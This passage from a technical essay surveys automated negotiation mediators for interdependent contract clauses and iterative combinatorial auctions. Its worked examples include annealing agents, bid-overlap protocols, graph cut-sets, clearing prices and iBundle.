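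The researchers in Helsinki also turned the method into a web program, Joint Gains, which acts as the mediator. They report using it successfully on a problem of regulating the water in a lake and river, which suits the method because water levels and flows are continuous. Their students used it to simulate a sale in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a price and a delivery time.

A contract either includes an optional clause or leaves it out, so a mediator cannot revise the draft by choosing a direction and taking a small step. When clauses depend on each other, the parties' utilities also have many peaks, so the argument for stopping no longer holds.

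### Voting on one clause at a time

Klein and colleagues designed a mediator for contracts of this kind. In the simplest version, the mediator starts with a random draft and adds or removes one clause at a time. Each party votes to accept or reject the change. If both accept, the mediator keeps the change. Otherwise, it goes back to the last draft that both accepted and tries another change.

The three-clause example shows how this can fail. Suppose the talks start from no deal and each party accepts a change only if it gains. As in a separate vote on each clause, only C passes. From C, the mediator can propose three changes:

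| Change from C | Party 1 | Party 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add A | 1 → 8 | 1 → −1 | party 2 rejects |
| add B | 1 → −1 | 1 → 3 | party 1 rejects |
| remove C | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | both reject |

The talks therefore end at C. Both parties would prefer AB, but reaching it requires adding two clauses and removing a third, and the mediator never proposes all three changes together.

With plain votes, the talks get stuck if they reach AB, AC, BC or ABC, just as they do at C. The first draft, or just the order of the proposals, can therefore decide the outcome. From a draft containing only A, both parties would accept adding either B or C, so the talks end at AB if the mediator proposes B first and at AC if it proposes C first. From a draft containing only B, they can end at BC, which is worse than AB for both parties.

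To see how much this matters in large contracts, Klein and colleagues simulated two software agents negotiating over 100 clauses, which gives about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Each agent had its own table of 100 rows and 100 columns, filled with random numbers between −1 and 1. An agent's utility for a contract was

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it is out, and Hᵢⱼ is the number in row i and column j. The entries on the diagonal are the values of single clauses, and the others are what pairs of clauses add or subtract. The researchers drew new tables for every run, so that the results would not depend on one lucky or unlucky set of preferences.

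Agents that accepted only improvements reached an average of 98% of the highest possible total utility when the issues were independent, but 87% when pairs of issues depended on each other. In one typical run, the mediator found only two changes that both agents would accept before the negotiation stalled.

### Accepting a loss for now

Klein and colleagues call agents that accept only improvements *hill-climbers*, because such an agent goes uphill until it reaches the nearest peak and then stays there. They compared them with *annealers*, which sometimes accept a worse contract in the hope of finding a better one later. The name comes from simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method that copies the slow cooling of metal. Each annealer has a "temperature" T that falls during the negotiation. If a change would lower its utility by ΔU, the annealer accepts it with probability

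P = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T)).

The published paper prints "max" instead of "min", which must be a mistake, since an agent following that rule would accept every contract.

In the three-clause example, adding A to an empty contract lowers party 2's score by two points. At a temperature of 2, an annealer in party 2's place would accept this 37% of the time. If the mediator then proposed B, both parties would accept it and reach AB, with four points each. At a temperature of 0.5, the annealer would accept A less than 2% of the time, and by the end of the negotiation it behaves just like a hill-climber.

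In the simulations, two annealers did much better than two hill-climbers, but an annealer paired with a hill-climber did badly. In each cell of the table below, the first two numbers are the utilities of agents 1 and 2, each as a share of that agent's own best possible utility. The number in brackets is their total utility as a share of the highest possible total.

| | Agent 2 hill-climbs | Agent 2 anneals |
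| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 hill-climbs | 0.73, 0.74 (0.86) | 0.99, 0.51 (0.86) |
| Agent 1 anneals | 0.51, 0.99 (0.86) | 0.84, 0.84 (0.98) |

An annealer at a high temperature accepts almost any change, while a hill-climber accepts only changes that benefit it. The hill-climber can therefore pull the draft towards its own nearest peak, which is unlikely to be a good place for the annealer. Each agent does better by hill-climbing, whatever the other does. It gets 0.99 instead of 0.84 against an annealer, and about 0.73 instead of 0.51 against a hill-climber. But if both hill-climb, they get about 0.73 each, when they could have had 0.84 each by both annealing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

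An agent could try to protect itself by watching how the other votes, since annealers accept many more proposals than hill-climbers do. Klein and colleagues tested a tit-for-tat agent, which starts as an annealer and switches to hill-climbing if it detects that the other agent is a hill-climber. The difference in voting only became clear after several hundred proposals, too late to recover fully, because the agents had settled between 40% and 60% of the final total in the first 100. Against a hill-climber, the tit-for-tat agent got a raw utility of 340, compared with 180 for an ordinary annealer and 400 for another hill-climber. Tit-for-tat therefore reduces the loss from cooperating but doesn't remove the dilemma, since a hill-climber facing an annealer still got 700, compared with 550 for an agent that annealed too.

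Starting the annealers at a low temperature didn't help much either. It removed the penalty, but the total was only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers.

Hill-climbing may also lose more utility than the percentages imply. In the raw figures, two hill-climbers had a combined utility of 800 and two annealers had 1,100, so the hill-climbers reached only 73% of the annealers' total. In the first set of results, the hill-climbers' 86% was 88% of the annealers' 98%. Both sets favour annealing, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

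### A mediator that follows up rejected drafts

Klein and colleagues escaped this dilemma by moving the annealing from the agents to the mediator. The agents can remain hill-climbers and reject anything that would make them worse off, so neither has to volunteer for a loss that the other might exploit. The mediator sometimes keeps a rejected draft and proposes further changes to it, but does this less often as the negotiation goes on. In the three-clause example, it could keep A after party 2 rejected it, then propose adding B, which both would accept.

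With plain votes to accept or reject, however, this mediator did significantly worse than two annealing agents. It could not tell whether a rejected change would hurt one agent a little and help the other a lot, or the reverse. The researchers therefore had each agent mark its vote as strong or weak, which made each vote two bits, and designed the agents to use strong and weak votes about equally often. The mediator scores a strong acceptance as 1, a weak acceptance as 0, a weak rejection as −1 and a strong rejection as −2, and accepts a change if the two agents' scores add up to zero or more. One agent's strong acceptance therefore outweighs the other's weak rejection, but not a strong rejection. The mediator still follows up some changes with negative scores.

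The extra bit is enough to solve the three-clause example, even without any annealing. Suppose that a party calls a change strong if it gains or loses at least 3 points. From C, truthful votes now lead to AC and then to ABC:

| Change | Party 1's vote | Party 2's vote | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C to AC | +7, strong accept | −2, weak reject | 0 | accepted |
| AC to ABC | −1, weak reject | +3, strong accept | 0 | accepted |
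| ABC to AB | −3, strong reject | +2, weak accept | −2 | rejected |
| ABC to AC | +1, weak accept | −3, strong reject | −2 | rejected |
| ABC to BC | −8, strong reject | +1, weak accept | −2 | rejected |

The talks end at ABC, which has the highest total, 9. In this example, they end there regardless of the starting contract or the order in which the mediator tries the changes, so the first draft no longer decides the outcome.

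At AC, party 2 is worse off than with no deal, and it gets back above zero only because the mediator then proposes B. If the mediator ran out of proposals at AC, party 2 would need the right to refuse the final draft. Party 2 may wish the talks had ended at AB, which would give it 4 points instead of 2. Without payments between the parties, a mediator that aims for the highest total will sometimes choose a contract that one side likes much less than another efficient one.

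In the simulations with 100 clauses and truthful votes, the mediator with strong and weak votes reached about 99% of the highest possible total, and each agent got 84% of its own best. Agents could gain by exaggerating, so Klein and colleagues added a parity rule to discourage it.

The high total also depends on the two agents having similar stakes. Both drew their tables from the same range of numbers and used strong votes about half the time, so a strong vote meant roughly as much from one as from the other. If every number in party 2's column were ten times larger, AB would have the highest total instead of ABC. But if party 2 then cast strong votes only for changes worth at least 30 points, its votes would be the same as before, and the talks would still end at ABC. That contract would still be efficient, but the mediator could not tell from the votes that party 2 had much more at stake.

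Random tables also may not resemble the preferences behind a real contract. The simulated agents cared only about single clauses and pairs of clauses. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this made the agents' utilities relatively easy to optimise, and they expected interactions among three or more clauses, which are common in practice, to produce harder problems. The three-clause example has such interactions, in the terms −2abc and −3abc, but it is too small for them to make optimisation much harder.

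Annealing is also slower. Hill-climbers settled after about 100 proposals, while annealers needed about 800. Software can easily handle 800 proposals, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ possible contracts, but few human negotiators would vote on that many drafts. Klein and colleagues point out that every vote also reveals something about a party's preferences to the others. They suggest that the parties could save time by telling the mediator which clauses are closely connected, so that it could concentrate on those groups first. The parties could also vote for whatever raised their combined utility. Two hill-climbers who did this each ended up better off than when both voted selfishly.

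### Why not simply ask for the utility functions?

Klein and colleagues doubted that auctions could handle contracts of this size. They argue that an auction over contract terms requires the parties to supply utility functions, which is hard when there are trillions of possible contracts that nobody has had time to explore. Auction research at the time mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the terms were independent. In a mediated negotiation, a party only has to judge whether one contract is better than another, which Klein and colleagues consider much more realistic.

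Their experiment is not a good test of this argument, because the simulated agents had complete utility functions. Each agent could have reported its function in full with at most 5,050 numbers, one for each clause and each pair of clauses. A centre that had collected those numbers could have searched for the best contract directly. The researchers did something similar to estimate the Pareto frontier, running an optimiser on weighted sums of the two agents' utilities. A party can also report a formula without having worked out its value for every contract, just as a haulier can describe dozens of bundles in a sentence.

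The argument is stronger when nobody has a formula for their own preferences. A manager may be able to tell at once which of two versions of a supply contract is better for the firm, and perhaps whether the difference is large, but not how much each of 4,950 pairs of clauses is worth. That manager's full report would be mostly guesses, and a centre that found the exact optimum of those guesses might do no better than a mediator who asked about one change at a time. This objection applies mainly to sealed auctions, because an auction run in rounds can also let bidders work out their preferences as they go.

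## Mediators that compute an agreement from bids and queries

A mediator who revises a single draft learns only how the parties react to that draft and to small changes in it. Other mediators collect information about many contracts and do the searching themselves, so they can find a good contract even if no chain of acceptable small changes leads to it.

### Bids on regions of contracts

*Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) describes a mediator that works from bids. Each party looks for contracts it likes and bids on those, without examining every possible contract.

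In this model, a party's preferences are a list of conditions, each worth some points if the contract meets it. Suppose that a contract has to settle a delivery week and a quantity, both from 0 to 9. Party 1 gets 30 points if delivery is in weeks 4–9 and the quantity is 2–7. It gets another 20 if delivery is in weeks 0–5. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Party 1 picks contracts at random. One of them is week 7 with a quantity of 5, which is worth 30.
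2. It tries to improve each pick with simulated annealing. Moving delivery to week 5 meets both conditions and raises the value to 50.
3. If the result is above a set threshold, party 1 bids on every contract that meets the same conditions. It bids 50 for weeks 4–5 with quantities 2–7.
4. The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each party, whose regions overlap. It chooses the combination with the highest total.

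Say party 2 bids 40 for weeks 5–8 with quantities 6–9, and 80 for weeks 0–3 with quantities 0–3. Only the first bid overlaps with party 1's, at week 5 and a quantity of 6 or 7, for a total of 90. Party 1 would get 20 points from early delivery, so a contract in party 2's second region would total 100. But if the threshold is 30, party 1 never bids on early delivery, so the mediator doesn't learn that this contract is better.

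The procedure is close to a sealed combinatorial auction, except that the winning bids have to overlap because the parties share one contract. The parties bid once and the mediator computes the result. Each party then pays the mediator the value of its winning bid, which gives it a reason to bid low. If the parties examined every contract and set their thresholds to zero, their bids would amount to complete utility functions, and the mediator could find the highest total by checking every combination of bids. The procedure is therefore best understood as a sealed auction in which each party reports only part of its utility function.

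The shortening is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten parties with 20 bids each produce about 10 trillion combinations. The designers found that their program could handle about 6.4 million, which allows 2,530 bids each for two parties, 186 for three, 23 for five and only 5 for ten. With five parties and seven issues, each party has 23 bids to cover ten million contracts, and about 40% of negotiations ended with no overlap among the parties' bids.

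Preferences with many sharp peaks make this worse. Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues found that bidding by sampling performed drastically worse when utilities were highly nonlinear. They got better results by having parties weigh the value of a bid against its chance of leading to a deal. A party might then bid on a large region it values moderately instead of a tiny one it values highly.

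### Bidding again with lower thresholds

Fujita, Ito and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Implementing A Threshold Adjusting Mechanism in Very Complex Negotiations*, turned this auction into a negotiation in rounds. Every party starts with a high threshold, so it bids only on its favourite contracts. If no bids overlap, the parties lower their thresholds and bid again. The party that has revealed least has to concede most. If party i's bids cover Rᵢ contracts and the figure for all parties together is R, its threshold falls by

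C(R − Rᵢ)/R,

where C is a constant. Suppose that C is 100 and that three parties have revealed 500, 300 and 200 contracts. Their thresholds then fall by 50, 70 and 80. A party can refuse to go below its reservation value.

The researchers tested this on three simulated parties with two to ten issues and ten possible answers to each. They ran 100 negotiations in every setting, with random conditions for each party. Thresholds started at 900 and could fall to 200, while the one-shot version fixed them at 200. Bidding in rounds revealed a much smaller share of the parties' preferences but lost some total utility, at most about a tenth of the highest possible total. The researchers estimated that highest total with simulated annealing because there were too many contracts to check, so all the procedures may have been further from the optimum than the figures suggest.

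The loss occurs because the mediator stops at the first agreement. In the delivery example, once both thresholds are at 40, the mediator finds the contract with a total of 90 and stops. Party 1 has not yet bid on the contract with a total of 100 because it would get only 20 points from it, which is below its threshold. Smaller reductions in the thresholds revealed less but took more rounds and made the mediator more likely to miss a contract with a higher total.

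An agreement of this kind is still on the Pareto frontier if the bids cover every contract above the thresholds. Any contract that dominated it would also be above the thresholds and have a higher total, so the mediator would have chosen that contract instead. Sampling weakens this argument, because a party may have overlooked the better contract.

Negotiating in rounds does not by itself solve the problem of too many combinations. *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2008) describes a protocol in which the mediator searches for overlaps between the bids of only two representatives. Each party tells the mediator how much it is willing to reveal, and the mediator picks the two willing to reveal the most. The other parties then accept or reject the proposals the mediator finds. If they reject everything, the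 thresholds fall and the mediator chooses representatives again. Each additional party adds one yes-or-no question per proposal instead of multiplying the number of combinations.

In their tests with five issues, this procedure always reached an agreement, while the one-shot auction failed more and more often as the number of parties rose above three. *Representative-based Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issue Negotiation Problems*, a fuller account by Fujita, Ito and Klein, reports a loss of no more than about 5% of the highest total. With 2 to 100 parties, the agreements reached over 80% of that total. But for this last test the researchers made sure that some contracts were acceptable to everyone, because a hundred parties with random preferences might otherwise have had nothing to agree on.

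The other parties can block a contract but have no say in which acceptable contract the mediator picks. If the representatives are indifferent between two contracts that the others would accept, the mediator may pick the one the others like much less. Fujita and colleagues recognise that contracts the representatives like may not be best for everyone else, and expect that changing the representatives between rounds will help.

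Their measure of privacy, the share of all possible contracts that a party's bids cover, also needs some care. As they added issues, the bids revealed more contracts, but the share fell because the number of possible contracts grew even faster. The measure also gives every contract the same weight, although a rival could learn more from an exact price for a party's favourite contract than from prices for many mediocre ones.

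*A Multi-Phase Protocol for Negotiation with Interdependent Issues* (Hattori, Klein and Ito, 2007) describes a protocol in which the parties and the mediator narrow down the set of possible agreements in several phases. It was practical for up to ten parties. *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space* (Fujita, 2011) uses secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography in which computers calculate with numbers that none of them can read. The mediators can then find an agreement without learning anyone's utilities, so a party that trusts the cryptography can give the procedure a lot of information without disclosing it to any person.

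### Splitting the contract into groups of issues

A mediator can also shrink the search by handling groups of related issues separately, since most issues may not interact. In *The Effect of Grouping Issues in Multiple Interdependent Issues Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2011), each party privately works out which issues depend on each other and sends the mediator only a list of groups. The mediator merges any groups that overlap, so if one party links issues 1 and 2 and the other links 1, 2 and 6, all three go into the same group. The parties then cast strong or weak votes on changes within each group, and the mediator combines the results.

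Dividing the issues into groups produced better contracts than voting on the whole contract at once, given honest votes and the same amount of computing. The advantage was greater when few issues interacted, because the method ignores any remaining links between groups. When those links matter, the best answers for two groups may not fit together.

Robu and Klein found a way to split the contract without ignoring any links. They write each party's utility as a polynomial, as in the example with clauses A, B and C, and call it *k-additive* if no term multiplies more than k issues together. They then draw it as a graph. Each issue is a point, and a line connects two issues if the polynomial has a term for that pair. A term for three or more issues becomes a *hyperedge*, which connects all of them at once. The mediator combines the parties' graphs into a joint graph of their total utility. For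 clauses A, B and C, the total is

U₁ + U₂ = a + 2c + 7ab + 4ac − 5abc.

The last term connects all three clauses, so the mediator cannot split this one. But in a larger contract, two groups of issues may be connected only through a few others, which Robu and Klein call the *cut-set*. Once the mediator fixes the answers to the cut-set issues, it can find the best answers for each group separately.

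Consider three other clauses, D, E and F, with a total utility of

−3d − e − f + 3de + 4df.

D interacts with both E and F, but E and F don't interact with each other, so D is the cut-set. Without D, E and F would each lower the total by 1, so the mediator leaves both out and the total is 0. With D, E adds 2 and F adds 3, so the mediator includes both. D itself subtracts 3, which leaves a total of 2, so the best contract contains all three clauses. A mediator who started from an empty contract and considered one clause at a time would have rejected each of them.

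If the cut-set has c issues and the two groups have p and q, the mediator has to evaluate

2^c (2^p + 2^q)

partial contracts, instead of 2^(c+p+q) complete ones. With only D, E and F, both formulas give 8, so splitting saves nothing. But with one cut-set issue and ten issues in each group, the number drops from 2,097,152 to 4,096. The result is still exact. Simulated annealing usually finds a good contract, while this method always finds the one with the highest total, provided that the graph is right and the parties answer honestly.

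### Results for large contracts

How much this helps depends on the graph. Robu and Klein randomly generated graphs of three kinds, each with 50 yes-or-no issues and 50 links. In a *scale-free* graph, a few issues have many links and most have only one or two. In a *small-world* graph, most links are between neighbouring issues and a few go further. In a *random* graph, any two issues are equally likely to be linked. An existing graph-splitting program, hMETIS, chose the cut-sets. The table gives the average number of times the mediator had to ask for a utility. The paper gives the number of graphs per average as 100 in one place and 10 in another.

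| Graph | Cut-set issues | Queries to find the highest total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale-free | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

Checking every contract would take about 10¹⁵ queries, so even the random graphs needed far fewer. The rows differ mostly because of the size of their cut-sets, since each extra issue in a cut-set doubles the number of cases to consider. Splitting the contract into more groups makes each group easier to solve but usually requires a larger cut-set. With 1,000 issues, the best compromise was about 40 groups of 25.

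The number of links between issues matters at least as much as the number of issues. When nearly every issue interacts with every other, no small cut-set exists, and the mediator has to check almost every possible agreement. The simulated agents of Klein and colleagues had preferences like this, because they put a value on every pair of clauses. The graph method would have been useless for them, although the annealing mediator came close to the highest total. The two sets of results apply to different kinds of negotiation, so neither shows that one method is better in general.

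Robu and Klein expect real preferences to have few links and to resemble scale-free graphs, which researchers have found in web services, online commerce and transport. This is plausible for some contracts, because a few clauses, such as the price or the delivery date, may well affect many others. But their evidence comes from other kinds of networks, and they do not measure anyone's preferences over a contract.

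Robu and Klein's claims about the largest contracts are also uncertain. They completed negotiations with up to 200 issues and calculated how much computation 500 to 2,000 issues would take. They also split scale-free graphs of up to 10,000 issues and found that the cut-set was still only 2.5% of the total, which they take as a sign that such negotiations may be manageable. But 2.5% of 10,000 is 250 issues, and by their formula the mediator would have to consider 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, combinations of answers to them. It could avoid this only by splitting the problem repeatedly, so that it never has to consider all 250 together. Robu and Klein mention that a recursive procedure could reduce the computation, but their formula doesn't include one.

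### Building a frontier from two rankings

Robu and Klein also designed a version that uses only comparison queries. The mediator asks each party which of two contracts it prefers until it can put the contracts in order for both parties. It then goes down party 1's list and keeps a contract only if party 2 prefers it to everything kept so far. In the example with clauses A, B and C, this gives:

| Party 1's order | Party 2's view | Result |
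| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AC | nothing to compare it with yet | keep |
| 2. ABC | better than AC | keep |
| 3. AB | better than AC and ABC | keep |
| 4. A, and all the rest | worse than AB | discard |

The mediator can stop at AB because it is party 2's favourite, and every contract further down is worse for both parties. The three contracts the mediator has kept are the whole Pareto frontier, which it found without either party giving a number.

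Asking for comparisons takes more queries than asking for values. Sorting n contracts takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or 24 for each party in this example, while eight numbers would have given the same order. In tests on scale-free graphs with 20 to 100 issues, finding the frontier by comparisons took 4 to 5.5 times as many queries as finding the highest total by values. With 50 issues, that would mean about 240,000 to 330,000 comparisons.

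With a large contract, the mediator first builds a frontier for each group of issues and then has to combine them. This is hard because options that are efficient within their own groups can form an inefficient combination. Suppose that one group can give either 10 points to party 1 or 1 point to party 2, while another can give either 1 point to party 1 or 10 points to party 2. All four options are efficient within their groups, but if each party gets the option worth 1, both would prefer the combination that gives them 10 each. The mediator can discover this only by asking about combinations, and each added group multiplies their number. Two groups with three efficient options each have 9 combinations, and ten such groups have 59,049.

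Since rankings don't show which contract has the highest total, the parties still need some other rule for choosing between AC, ABC and AB.

### How much the mediator knows in advance

Robu and Klein's mediator needs some private information in advance, although they claim that a mediator needs none. It starts by splitting the joint graph, so it must already know which issues interact for at least one of the parties. This information can be sensitive. For example, if a supplier's graph links the delivery date to the quantity, the buyer could guess that the supplier is short of capacity. The version by Fujita and colleagues requires somewhat less information, because each party reports only groups of issues, not the individual links between them.

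A bigger problem is that the mediator makes more queries than it needs. A joint graph with 50 issues and 50 links has only 100 coefficients, one for each issue and one for each link, so a mediator who knows the graph could find them all with 100 value queries to each party. In the three-clause example, party 1 values A at 3, B at −2 and AB at 4, so the coefficient of ab must be 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, which matches the polynomial. With all the coefficients, the mediator could calculate the value of any contract without further queries. It would still need 60,669 evaluations on a scale-free graph, but it could do them on its own computer.

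The mediator wouldn't need the graph. If the parties care only about single issues and pairs, each party's polynomial has at most 1,275 coefficients, and 1,275 value queries would reveal both the coefficients and the links between issues. Robu and Klein report 60,669 queries for their easiest case, about fifty times as many, and a party that answered that many value queries would normally have revealed its whole utility function. Their figures are therefore good evidence that a computer can find the best contract quickly, but they don't show that a mediator can find it while learning less than a sealed auction would.

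One reply is that a party may be able to judge contracts without knowing its coefficients. A firm might have a simulation of its supply chain that estimates the profit from any contract, even though nobody at the firm could write down a formula. The mediator could still calculate coefficients from the simulation, but it would have to ask about odd contracts with only one or two clauses, for which the estimates may be poor. The errors can also add up. If each of the 50 issues has exactly two links and every answer could be wrong by up to 1 point, the calculated value of a contract with all 50 clauses could be wrong by 100 points, whereas the answer to a direct question about that contract would be wrong by at most 1.

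This reply holds only if software answers the queries. A person who answered one query per second would need almost 17 hours for the scale-free case and more than nine days for the random one. A party therefore needs a program that can evaluate contracts, and in many cases it could send that program to the mediator instead of answering queries.

The other reply is that comparison queries keep magnitudes private, so the mediator never finds out whether a point is worth a thousand dollars or a million. This is an advantage over reporting numbers, most clearly for parties that fear a rival will use the information in their next deal. The answers still reveal which contracts a party prefers and which clauses it would give up to get others.

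### Agreement from rankings alone

A party can also keep most of its ranking private. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) describes a procedure for parties that have preferences but no utilities, and that don't want to report those preferences. The procedure decides the issues in a random order. In each round, each party secretly picks the open partial contract that could still lead to the best result for itself, excluding any it has already picked. Once both parties have picked the same partial contract, even in different rounds, the procedure splits it according to the next issue. The first phase ends when both have picked the same complete contract.

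With clauses A, B and C in that order, the talks take five rounds:

| Round | Party 1 picks | Party 2 picks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A in | A in | match, so split on B |
| 2 | A in, B out | A in, B in | no match |
| 3 | A in, B in | A out | match on A in, B in, so split on C |
| 4 | ABC | AB | no match |
| 5 | AB | ABC | match on both |

In round 2, party 1 leaves B out because it hopes for AC, its favourite. Party 2 doesn't agree, so in round 3 party 1 moves to its next best hope, ABC. AB and ABC, which are both on the frontier, end with two picks each, and the procedure chooses between them at random.

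The first phase can't end at a contract if both parties strictly prefer another. Each party starts with the outcomes it hopes for most and works down, so it would have picked every partial contract leading to the better one before picking the worse one. The parties would have met at the better contract first. But the first phase can miss a contract that would help one party and make no difference to the other. In the second phase, each party therefore names any remaining contracts that it likes as much as the agreement or cannot compare with it, and the other party may switch to one of them. Li and colleagues prove that the result is Pareto-efficient, but they don't claim that it is fair. It also need not have the highest total, and in this example it falls one point short half the time.

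In simulations with 100 yes-or-no issues, each party considered about 155 contracts on average and made 411 comparisons over 168 rounds. With 10 issues it made 45, so comparisons grew roughly in proportion to the number of issues. These counts are far below the hundreds of thousands of comparisons in Robu and Klein's method, partly because Li and colleagues look for one or a handful of efficient contracts instead of the whole frontier.

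The other reason is that the parties do much of the computation themselves. To choose a partial contract, a party has to know the best way to complete it, and the 411 comparisons don't include the effort of working that out. This was easy in the simulations because the parties' preferences took the form of *CP-nets*, which are sets of rules such as "if A is in, I would rather have B in too". As long as the rules aren't circular, a party can find its best completion by settling the issues one after another. A party with 100 clauses and a value for every pair would face a hard optimisation problem each time it considered a new partial contract.

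## Keeping the auction but running it in rounds

Like a mediator, an auctioneer can question bidders in rounds and stop once the answers show who should get what, so many of the arguments for mediators are only arguments against sealed bids. Parkes (2006) argues in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* that the prices in each round help bidders decide which bundles are worth thinking about.

To sell a single item, the auctioneer may need to know little about what the bidders would pay. In Parkes's example, three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 6. The first two bid against each other until the price passes 8 and the second drops out. The third never has to bid. The auctioneer can sell to the first bidder for 8, which is the VCG payment, without finding out how much more that bidder would have paid.

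### Raising prices until the bids fit together

When several items are for sale, the auctioneer posts a price for each one and asks every bidder which bundle it would buy at those prices. If two bidders want the same item, the auctioneer raises that item's price and asks again. The auction ends when no two bidders want the same item.

Suppose that a government is selling two radio licences, N for the north and S for the south, to bidders with these values:

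| | N | S | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder 1 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| Bidder 2 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

If the price of a contested licence goes up by 2 each time, the auction takes four rounds:

| Round | Price of N | Price of S | Bidder 1 wants | Bidder 2 wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | both | both |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | both | both |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | N | N |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | N | S |

At the final prices, each bidder gains 3 and the seller receives 10, for a total value of 16. No other allocation can be worth more, because each bidder has its favourite bundle and so could not gain more than 3 at these prices, and the seller could not receive more than 10. The same reasoning works for any number of items and bidders. *Clearing prices* are prices at which every bidder gets its favourite bundle and the seller could not earn more by selling differently. Any procedure that finds an efficient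 allocation must also find clearing prices, at least implicitly.

The auctioneer has learned that this allocation is best, but has learned very little about the bidders' values. Bidder 1 would have given the same four answers if it had valued N at 90 and both licences at 93.

### When no item prices clear the market

The example works because the licences are *substitutes*. According to Parkes, this means that if some prices rise, a bidder still wants the items in its bundle whose prices have not changed. Clearing prices for single items always exist if every bidder has such preferences, and this condition is also almost necessary. Clearing prices may not exist if some bidders need items in combination.

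A patent, *Method and computer system for conducting a progressive, price-driven combinatorial auction*, gives an example. Bidder 1 would pay 3 for two items together and nothing for either alone. Bidder 2 would pay 2 for either item, and no more for both. The best allocation gives both items to bidder 1. To stop bidder 2 from asking for one, the auctioneer must price each at 2 or more, but then the pair costs at least 4 and bidder 1 doesn't want it. If the auctioneer raises prices in small steps, bidder 1 drops out when each item costs slightly more than 1.5. Bidder 2 then takes one item and the other goes unsold, for a total value of 2 instead of 3.

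If prices can only rise, the auctioneer cannot always find the best allocation, even by using all the answers from earlier rounds instead of only the final prices. Blumrosen and Nisan prove this in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions*. In their example, bidder 1 values two items at 2 together and each alone at an unknown amount between 0 and 1. Bidder 2 values either item, or both, at 2. The best allocation gives bidder 1 whichever single item it values more and bidder 2 the other.

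While both prices are below 1, bidder 1 asks for the pair, so the auctioneer learns nothing about the bidder's values for the single items. To learn one of those values, the auctioneer has to raise the price of the other item above 1. Bidder 1 would never pay that much for the other item alone, and the price can't come down again, so the auctioneer can learn only one of the two values.

In this small case, the average loss is under 2% if the unknown values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Losses can be much larger in the worst case. With n bidders and m items, no auction with rising item prices can guarantee a share of the highest total greater than 4/n or 4/√m, whichever is larger. For 20 bidders and 400 items, that limit is 20%. An auctioneer who can lower prices as well as raise them is not bound by this limit, but may need an enormous number of rounds.

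### Prices for bundles

The other solution is to price whole bundles. *iBundle* (Parkes, 1999) introduced an auction of this kind. In each round, bidders bid on bundles and the auctioneer finds the combination of bids that would raise the most money. Bidders who would win nothing can then raise their bids, and the auction ends when none of them wants to. In the patent's example, bidder 2 stops at 2 and bidder 1 wins the pair for slightly more. The auctioneer can charge bidder 1 this amount for the pair while quoting bidder 2 a price of 2 for a single item.

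In *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, Parkes and Ungar prove that iBundle finds the best allocation if bidders always bid on the bundle they like best at the current prices. Blumrosen and Nisan show that iBundle's complexity is necessary, because an auction with rising prices can find the best allocation for all preferences only if it has separate prices for bundles and can charge different bidders different prices for the same bundle.

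The drawback is that the auction takes longer and needs far more prices. Eighteen items form 262,143 possible bundles. *Adaptive Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions* cites laboratory experiments with up to 18 items in which iBundle was about as efficient as auctions with item prices but took many more rounds. The paper proposes a compromise. The auctioneer starts with item prices and adds a discount or surcharge for a combination only when the bids show that simpler prices can't clear the market. The resulting prices are polynomials, like the utilities for clauses A, B and C. In simulations with several types of preferences, this auction's lowest average efficiency for any type was 93.2%, while the lowest averages for auctions with a fixed price structure ranged from 46.8% to 81.0%. However, the prices can fall as well as rise, which makes it harder for bidders to manage a budget.

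Auctions run in rounds can also end with VCG payments, as Parkes and Ungar (2002) showed in *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* by extending iBundle. To calculate these payments, the auctioneer has to learn what the best allocation would be without each bidder in turn. Some designs run a separate series of prices for each missing bidder, but bidders have little reason to bid carefully in a series that only determines what someone else pays. Lahaie and Lubin (2026), in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, get the same information from a single series. They tested their design on a simulated auction of loans based on Bank of England data. With rising prices, it took no more rounds than an auction designed only to find clearing prices, and used about a tenth as many demand queries as the design with several series.

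### The clock auction and the cost of rounds

Governments selling radio spectrum have often used the *combinatorial clock auction*, which combines rounds with a sealed auction. *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2014) describes how it works. In the clock stage, the auctioneer raises item prices until nothing is over-demanded. In the sealed stage that follows, bidders can raise their earlier bids and bid on other packages. The auctioneer then uses the bids from both stages to find the allocation with the highest total value of bids. The winners pay core-selecting prices close to the VCG payments. Many sales have a third stage, in which companies that won a quantity of spectrum then bid for particular frequencies.

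The sealed stage makes up for some of the limits of item prices, because a bidder can offer 3 for a pair without offering anything for either item alone. But it gives bidders a reason to hide their plans until the end. Auctioneers therefore impose *activity rules*, which stop a company that asks for little in the early rounds from asking for much more later. Ausubel and Baranov see a difficult trade-off. If the sealed bids can change the outcome a lot, the clock stage matters little. If the rules are so strict that the clock stage settles the winners, the sealed bids may affect only the prices.

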